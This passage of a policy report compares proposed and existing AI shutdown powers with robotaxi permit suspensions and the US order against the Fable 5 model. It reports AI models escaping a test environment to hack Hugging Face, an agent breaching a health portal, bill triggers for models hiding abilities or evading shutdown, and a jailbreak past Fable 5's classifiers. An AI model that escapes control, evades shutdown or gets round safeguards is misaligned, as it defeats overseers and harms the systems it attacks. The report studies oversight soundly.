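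In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary would decide whether to order a shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Possible grounds include conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage, a loss of control over a model, and a model's attempts to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order.

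According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Regulators could start with milder steps, such as slowing a model down or limiting who can use it. Developers would have to build the technical means to shut their models down, report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, and keep records that investigators could examine.

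The bill generally covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would therefore not cover a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model, even though small firms can most easily close and reopen under another name.

Leading senators were negotiating an AI bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. A power to block releases would be of limited use against a model that people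 already rely on, unless the final text also covered models already released.

Anthropic wrote its own draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October. Its threshold is an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

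Anthropic's draft AI bill sets nearly the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department could not order a model's suspension itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model available.

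That last complaint may be overstated, since a judge who had found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be very unlikely to ignore that risk. The lack of deference is a bigger problem, because a judge with no technical training would have to settle a dispute about a model's abilities from scratch, probably while the model was still running.

Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that a dangerous model would probably be harder to block under the draft than it is now.

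Hashim grants that the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies "sensible", but after the criticism the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company also suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

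### Britain and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but isn't a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, and the committee warns that this doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. By September, members of the House of Lords had already asked for emergency shutdown powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

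The government has proposed a narrower measure. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the amendment, says that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. A developer could come under these powers if an energy company or a data centre used its model. As Smith describes them, the sanctions would apply to refusing an inspection rather than to running a dangerous system.

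On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The first is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. The others are transparency (including rapid reporting of incidents), independent verification, and the use of AI for good. None of the four names an authority that could order a shutdown.

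Any British or Australian power would also have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could stop a company from selling a model to British users, but only the company's home government can easily compel it to switch the model off everywhere. In July the US secretary of state asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, after the White House abruptly restricted new models.

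Australia's proposal came on 10 November 2026, when it set out six duties for AI companies, five months after the Medicare breach.

The table compares the main powers. A dash marks a point that published accounts of a proposal leave open.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Evidence needed | Penalty for defiance | Appeal | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 79 (in force) | National authority or AI Office | Risk to health, safety or rights, and a broken rule | An investigation | National penalties; the authority can also impose a ban itself | Courts | Fix the fault |
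| EU Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Commission's own assessment | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | EU courts | Meet the request or offer binding promises |
| US export controls (in force) | Commerce Department | Security concern; no public threshold | No public standard | Fines and prison | Very limited | Department lifts the order |
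| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Commerce secretary | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn damage | Preliminary view for up to 45 days, then a written finding | Up to $10m a day; up to 10 years in prison | Department hearing, then federal court | Meet criteria stated in the order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Homeland security secretary | 10 deaths, $100m damage, loss of control or evading shutdown | — | Up to $20m a day | — | — |
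| Senate draft (proposed) | US government | Model judged unsafe | — | — | Federal court | — |
| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act | Judge decides without deference | — | — | — |
| UK Cyber Bill amendment (tabled October 2026) | Ministers | Refusing inspection or testing | — | Sanctions | — | — |

### Who could have acted on the Medicare breach

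The Australian government didn't know about the breach between June and September, so it could not have acted under any law to restrict what the agent did during that time.

Once the news was out, the US Commerce Department had the strongest existing power. It could have restricted OpenAI's model within hours, as it did with Fable 5, but it might not have considered a minor breach of another country's health portal reason enough. Since August, Article 93 of the AI Act had allowed the European Commission to ask OpenAI to restrict the model in the EU. But the breach probably wasn't a serious incident under the Act, because it apparently caused no grave harm and Australian patients' data is largely outside EU law. A European withdrawal also wouldn't have stopped the agent in Australia unless OpenAI chose to withdraw the model everywhere.

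The American bills might have brought the breach to light sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. The breach would count only if it was a "loss of control" of the model, a term the bill doesn't define. Even then, OpenAI would have reported confidentially to the US Commerce Department, and the bill doesn't require the department to tell the country whose portal the agent had entered.

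The penalty for keeping quiet also looks too small. The bill sets it at up to $1 million a day, or about $90 million for three months, far less than the $532 million needed to deter hiding in the earlier example.

A suspension would have been harder to justify than a report. The breach fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But the FRONTIER Act's test covers future risk, so the commerce secretary could have argued that an agent able to break into a government portal might do far more harm elsewhere. OpenAI would have replied that one minor breach doesn't make a catastrophe imminent, and under Anthropic's draft it would probably have persuaded a judge.

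The AI Kill Switch Act is the most likely of these bills to have allowed an order. Under the bill, loss of control alone is grounds for an order, apparently with no minimum amount of harm required, and the homeland security secretary could have chosen a milder measure than a shutdown.

A milder order would have made more sense in any case. It only needed to stop an agent from acting on other people's websites, and hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's models for other things. The FRONTIER Act also allows orders that cover only certain uses of a model, so the secretary could have barred the agent from government portals and left ordinary chat alone. The Act covers a developer's internal use too, which matters because the models that hacked Hugging Face were still in a research environment, where a ban on sales would not have stopped them.

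### How high the threshold should be

The main argument for a high threshold is that officials can misuse a low one. A government that can suspend any model it calls risky can punish a company for criticising it, or favour a competitor. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects its experience of being targeted by a capricious government. Arbitrary orders also do little to deter unsafe practices, because being careful doesn't protect a developer from them.

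Critics of regulation also argue that uncertainty keeps useful models away. Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no power to halt deployment at the time, so the delays there must have had other causes, though a badly defined power could well cause more delays.

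But a high threshold makes suspensions so rare that developers may ignore the threat. If one grave incident in 50 met the threshold, the developer in the earlier example would take care only if a suspension cost it at least $3.3 billion, or nearly three years of profit from the system. A 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act would cost it far less unless the secretary kept renewing the order.

The death thresholds in the bills aren't directly comparable, because some count harm that has happened and others count harm that might. The AI Kill Switch Act's ten-death trigger requires that people have already died, while the FRONTIER Act, with a threshold of 50, would let the commerce secretary act before anyone is hurt. Because it is hard to prove the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, the standard of proof probably matters more than the number of deaths. This is why the FRONTIER Act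 and Anthropic's draft could work so differently despite having nearly the same thresholds.

The right threshold for an order also depends on its cost. If a shutdown would cost users $200 million and might prevent a $1 billion disaster, it is worthwhile only if the chance of preventing the disaster is above 20%. Barring an agent from government portals might cost users $5 million, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of preventing the same disaster were above 0.5%. A law that requires the same proof for both will either allow shutdowns too easily or block cheap precautions. The FRONTIER Act has this fault because it applies the same test, imminent catastrophe, to minor restrictions and full suspensions. The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act are closer to the right approach.

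The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders need less evidence than its final ones but expire within 45 days, which limits the damage from a mistake. They resemble the American drink-driving laws that suspend a licence soon after a failed breath test. Those laws worked better than the ones that require a court to act first, as Anthropic's draft does. But a breath test is far more reliable than any current forecast of what a model will do, so early orders against AI developers would more often be wrong. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or two would protect developers from the worst mistakes without making the government wait for permission to act.

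## Driverless-car permits suspended or threatened

Driverless taxis are among the few widely used AI systems that already need permits that regulators can withdraw. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing cars without a driver and another for offering them to the public. The state has long had a power similar to the one legislators now propose for general AI models, and has used it several times.

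### Cruise

In August 2023, California let two companies expand their robotaxi services in San Francisco: Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A week later, two Cruise cars crashed on the same night, and a passenger was hurt. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night (SFist, 2023). The limit would last until Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions", according to the statement printed by Mission Local (2023). The DMV also reserved the right to suspend Cruise's permits, so the company had a clear warning that it could lose them.

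On 2 October a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention that the car then moved again. The DMV heard about this from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had relied on playing the video instead of telling regulators about the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them.

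The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but this would not pause the suspension, and police could impound any car that violated it. The DMV also ordered Cruise to stop driverless testing. Dnistran (2023) noted in *California Suspends GM's Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks* that Cruise could still test with a safety driver at the wheel. The ban had "no set time", according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), and would end when Cruise showed that it had corrected the faults.

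Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in every other state too. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so they would stay still after a crash like this one. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal car-safety regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

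The suspension's role in Cruise's closure is hard to isolate because at least three things happened at once. California's order applied only in that state. Cruise chose to stop elsewhere, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. It was also losing well over $1 billion a year, and GM blamed the closure on the time and money needed to expand and on growing competition. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any suspension, so cost alone can be enough to end such a company. The suspension probably made the cost harder to justify, because Cruise kept paying engineers while Waymo kept winning customers.

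The DMV's two reasons for the suspension are just as hard to separate. It learned about the dragging from another agency, and learned at the same time that Cruise had left this out. It suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving the full video. Nobody can tell whether it would have suspended a company that had described the dragging on the first day. If it would have, Cruise's rivals learned that they will lose the permit after a bad crash whatever they disclose, which gives them a reason to hide the next one. If it wouldn't have, they learned that disclosing a crash promptly can help them keep the permit.

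The fines against Cruise did little to settle whether the threat of losing a permit deters unsafe practices. They totaled about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on the company.

The suspension worked almost perfectly as incapacitation, meaning that it kept the cars from operating without a driver. Violations would have been easy to spot because the cars have a rack of sensors on the roof and nobody at the wheel, whereas police can easily overlook a person driving with a suspended license.

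### Smaller steps than a full suspension

The California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) proposed a firmer power to take "incremental enforcement measures" when an incident doesn't call for a full suspension. The state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit the size of a company's fleet and restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

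Halving a fleet roughly halves its crashes if each remaining car drives as much as before, but it makes no car safer. Limiting where the cars can drive removes the danger specific to those places. If a company does 10% of its driving on freeways but 60% of its risk of a fatal crash comes from there, banning it from freeways removes 60% of the risk and only a tenth of the service. A fleet cap would have to remove 60% of the cars to do the same. But the regulator has to know where the danger is, and a limit on location would not have fixed Cruise's fault, since a car can trap a pedestrian on any street.

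The new rules also let police send a company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Mondaq's *Californian autonomous vehicles get a revised regulatory load* describes a version of the rules in which an officer could mark a notice as a priority, and the company would have to notify the DMV within 24 hours. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct them to leave within two minutes. If its cars break such an order, the company may face a restriction or suspension.

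The notices are a little like demerit points, and they record the kind of small, frequent failings that a points system for AI would need to count. But unlike a driver with nine points out of 12, a company can't tell how close it is to a penalty, because the DMV didn't announce how many notices lead to one.

In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV separately proposed that testing permits last one year and that a company could not renew a suspended permit until the suspension ended. This would make any suspension more difficult for the company.

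Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a similar range of sanctions. It makes a company legally responsible for how its self-driving car drives. If the car breaks the rules, the government can order the company to fix the problem, make it compensate for the harm, fine it, or change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier sentences if somebody is killed or seriously injured. That offence seems to fit a case like Cruise's. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of whether these penalties change what companies do.

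### Waymo and the freeways

California's first big test of a graduated restriction came in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless rides and testing on any freeway in the state (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

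Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order changed Waymo's permit but did not suspend it. Waymo's cars kept running on ordinary streets, where they make more than half a million trips a week nationwide. Waymo said the freeway incidents near Burlingame had caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

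The DMV took six days to act, compared with 22 for Cruise. One comparison is weak evidence, especially because Cruise's full video arrived late, but it is consistent with the earlier argument that regulators impose milder penalties more readily. However, the public didn't learn of the order until 17 November, and until then it could deter only the company that received it.

This was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year. It had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars had repeatedly driven into closed work zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and, according to a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), kept the cars off freeways while it developed a fix.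 It resumed freeway rides in late July, but its cars entered a work zone again a little over three months later.

So the first halt did not prevent a repeat, although Waymo had strong reasons to avoid one. Waymo may have resumed too soon, or it may have tried hard to fix the problem and failed. A developer can't make its software recognise a closed lane just by deciding to, the way a motorist returning from a ban can decide to slow down. It can only choose how much to test and how long to wait, and no penalty changes that. In terms of the earlier formula, the difference between *p0* and *p1* was smaller than Waymo thought.

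The fix may still have helped, but no one can know unless Waymo publishes its freeway mileage and every work-zone incident from before May and after July.

KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV's ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to Popa, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This requires more than promising to fix one fault, so it should discourage Waymo from repairing only what the DMV complained about.

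### School buses, and a request that Waymo refused

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why a narrow repair isn't enough. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children. In September 2025, Waymo released software that sometimes made its cars set off too early after stopping for a bus, because it calculated that they were blocking the bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, and the company decided on a formal recall on 2 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

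Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined and said its fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes the incident. The repaired software worked as intended, but the car broke the law because of a human mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are not a high standard of comparison here.

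In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If that continues, Waymo will have eventually improved without a suspension.

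Texas could do little more than ask in 2025, because the state had barred its cities from regulating driverless cars and did not yet require a permit. A law passed that year requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, which can suspend or restrict it if their cars endanger the public. Waymo responded very differently to California's order and the Texan request, which fits the idea that a power to suspend changes how companies respond. But stopping freeway rides may also have disrupted Waymo's business less than leaving school districts would have.

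### China stops everyone from growing

In March 2026 around 100 of Baidu's robotaxis suddenly stopped on the streets of Wuhan, China, and stranded some passengers in fast traffic (Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026)). China then stopped issuing new permits to any driverless-car company, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026)). Three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out reviews.

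Companies could keep their existing cars on the road but could not add more, start new pilot projects or enter new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended during the investigation. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* adds that Reuters could not verify this and that the ministries did not comment, so the details are less certain than in the American cases.

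A freeze on growth costs a company money but hardly affects its current passengers, much like an order to stop signing up new customers. Investors seem to have noticed the cost, as Baidu's shares fell 3.9% and its rivals' shares fell by less.

Freezing new permits for the whole industry, though, gives each company less reason to be careful, because it can lose its new permits when a competitor fails. But a shared punishment also gives companies a reason to warn each other about faults and to press the worst of them to improve. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the number of companies. With three or four, each can hope to influence the others, but with 50, each has little control over whether a freeze happens.

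The freeze may also have been a precaution rather than a punishment. If regulators feared that other companies' cars could fail in the same way, it made sense to stop every fleet from growing until they had checked those cars.

### Tesla and the word "Autopilot"

Tesla is the clearest case of a company that changed its conduct to avoid a suspension. From May 2021, its website advertised driver-assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", though both need an attentive driver. In November 2023, the DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. Two years later, a judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

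The DMV accepted the findings on 16 December 2025 but gave Tesla a chance to fix the problem first (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently shelved the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". The sales ban would not begin for 90 days (Transport Topics, *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*). Tesla complied in February 2026 and lost no sales days (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

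Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and made clear that "Full Self-Driving" needs a driver's supervision. It had also discontinued Autopilot in the United States in January. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) calls the resulting shift to Full Self-Driving "convenient".

The DMV's demand was about wording. Its director said he wanted Tesla "to properly brand these vehicles", and Tesla largely did, although it kept a product name that suggests the car drives itself. Misleading names matter because they may lead people to stop watching the road, but nobody has shown that Tesla's drivers became more attentive after February 2026. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how often the cars warned inattentive drivers, or how often they crashed with the system on, before and after the change.

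The threat worked under almost ideal conditions. Tesla knew exactly what to change, the deadline and the penalty, and changing a name would cost far less than losing a month of sales in its biggest American market. Few demands to make an AI system safer are as easy to state or to meet. Even so, more than four years passed between the first advertisements and the change.

The case also didn't obviously make Tesla more cautious elsewhere. By September 2026 NHTSA was investigating the company for putting its driverless taxi, the Cybercab, on the road in Austin without the kind of federal exemption that Amazon's Zoox had applied for and received. Bode (2026), a blogger highly critical of Tesla, sees this as part of a habit of taking regulatory shortcuts. Being investigated doesn't mean Tesla broke the rules, but its behaviour resembles that of the Danish drivers who mainly avoided the offence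 they had been punished for.

### Whether rivals became more careful after Cruise

Waymo is the first company to check for signs that Cruise's suspension deterred others, and some of its later conduct is encouraging. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash the same day, according to NHTSA's summary of the case. It has also restricted its cars' operation before anyone ordered it to. When it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather limits while it worked on a repair, according to another NHTSA notice.

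Waymo may have reported the crash quickly because it had seen Cruise suspended, or it may always have reported crashes quickly. Federal rules would have required a report within days anyway. To tell whether the suspension changed Waymo's behavior, a researcher would need to know how quickly Waymo reported similar crashes before October 2023.

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers the miles that companies drove on test permits in a year and the times a safety driver had to take over. But these figures leave out paid rides on a deployment permit, which make up most of Waymo's driving. Companies also didn't have to report stalled cars to the DMV before the new rules, although stalled cars were among the main complaints about Cruise.

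The number of companies testing driverless cars with a driver has fallen from 58 to 36, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. Some may have stopped because they feared suspension, others because they lacked money. The same paper describes Waymo as the only driverless-car company with a deployment permit, so a study of how deployed rivals in California responded to Cruise's suspension would cover only one company.

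There is no good comparison group either. Waymo runs much the same software everywhere, so any extra care it took because of California would also make its cars safer in Texas, where it had no permit to lose. Comparing its crash rates in the two states would therefore show no effect. Its software was improving in any case, and the DMV was putting little pressure on it. On 21 November 2025, with the federal school-bus investigation still open, the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

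The new notices of noncompliance may eventually allow a better test of deterrence. Police will probably issue far more notices than the DMV issues suspensions, and the notices will cover every company with cars on the road. If the freeway ban on Waymo made its competitors more careful, their violations per mile should fall after the news came out on 17 November 2026, but not during the previous six days, when only Waymo and the state knew about the ban.

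## Chatbots and frontier models taken offline by governments

A government that wants a chatbot offline usually has no permit it can suspend, unlike California with Cruise. Governments seem to order chatbots offline rarely, though it is hard to say how rarely.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, come closest to a count. They took 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry, and had a language model list the responses to the incident that each article reported. They sorted the responses in 6,893 entries into 32 types. The table groups some of these types and gives the range across the three databases.

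| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Courts, police, regulators or legislators acted | 34–45% |
| Somebody investigated the incident | 30–43% |
| Somebody restricted or withdrew the system | 20–25% |
| The company denied responsibility or refused to act | 3–4% |

None of these rows is a count of shutdown orders. The first includes lawsuits, fines and new reporting duties as well as suspensions, and the third includes companies that voluntarily switched off a feature. The figures probably also overstate official action, because journalists are more likely to cover a lawsuit or a ban than a quiet repair to a model.

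Popchanovska and colleagues also trace five groups of incidents in detail, and no government took a system offline in any of them. Judges fined lawyers who had cited invented cases, and a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. The news site CNET chose to pause its AI-written articles, telling staff in January, and by February was reportedly preparing to resume them. The dataset is public, so a researcher could get a better count by reading the entries labelled with both a restriction and a regulator's action.

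### Why the US government stopped Fable 5

The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 is the best documented, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic rates as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners, for defending software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safety depends on extra safeguards meant to hold back the dangerous skills.

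The most important safeguards are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what it unlocks. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a minor jailbreak may unlock only routine debugging. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 when the ban ended.

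Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known.

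The government explained itself much less fully. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back. The official said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

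Officials gave two different reasons for the ban. Anthropic could end the ban by fixing the jailbreak if that was the problem, but no change to the classifiers would help if the government needed time to protect its own networks. In that case, the ban was purely incapacitation. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, although that model has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the model.

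When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, the terms he gave all concerned Anthropic's conduct. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to tell the government when it found people misusing its models, and to help write standards for later ones.

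There is a reasonable case for the order. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and officials couldn't know whether somebody would soon find a way to widen the jailbreak. Anthropic expects universal jailbreaks to be found eventually. Suppose officials saw a 1% chance that leaving Fable 5 online for three more weeks would lead to a $10 billion attack, and thought a shutdown would cost users $50 million. The expected harm from waiting would be $100 million, twice the cost of the shutdown. But if nine in ten of the possible attackers could do the same damage with another model, the shutdown would prevent only $10 million of expected harm, less than it would cost users.

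Critics outside the company mostly attacked how the government acted. Transformer agrees that private companies shouldn't decide what risks society bears, and thinks that dangerous models probably need government oversight. But it calls this order arbitrary because the government didn't base it on formal testing or an agreed threshold. It adds that the government's bad relations with Anthropic make it hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attack on a company that officials disliked. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

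*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises both AI companies and the government. Companies decide case by case who may use their strongest models, without shared standards, and some observers saw the restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt. The government's voluntary testing scheme is no more open, since it uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers.

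### Whether the order made anyone safer

Anthropic found that weaker models could spot the same flaws, which suggests that the ban prevented little. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department had no power to switch off. But these tests cover only one technique. A wider jailbreak of Fable 5 might have given users access to capabilities that no other public model had. That possibility is a better reason for the ban than the flaws Amazon found.

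The lasting change to the product was the new classifier. But when it blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to the older Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. The user may therefore get much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request.

The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did. Anthropic hasn't said how many more, but even a small increase could affect a lot of people. Suppose Fable 5 receives 10 million coding requests a day, of which 1,000 use the reported technique. If the classifier stops 99% of those, it blocks about 990 a day. If it also wrongly blocks an extra 1% of harmless requests, about 100,000 more of them fail each day, or roughly 100 for every jailbreak it stops.

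The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the order. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This suggests that Fable 5 was already well protected before the order, which weakens the case that the order made it safer. A better test would have outside experts attack both versions with techniques that Anthropic had not seen and publish their success rate against each.

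Anthropic's other promises may matter more than the classifier, because they could help people find problems nobody has anticipated. The company said it would give the government earlier and wider access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme through which outside researchers can report jailbreaks.

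It is unclear how much of this resulted from the order. Government testers had worked on Fable 5 before its launch, and Anthropic says the list mixes existing work with new proposals. The promises are also voluntary. They will have changed Anthropic's behaviour if, for example, the company delays a profitable launch because a government tester found a fault.

### What other developers could learn from it

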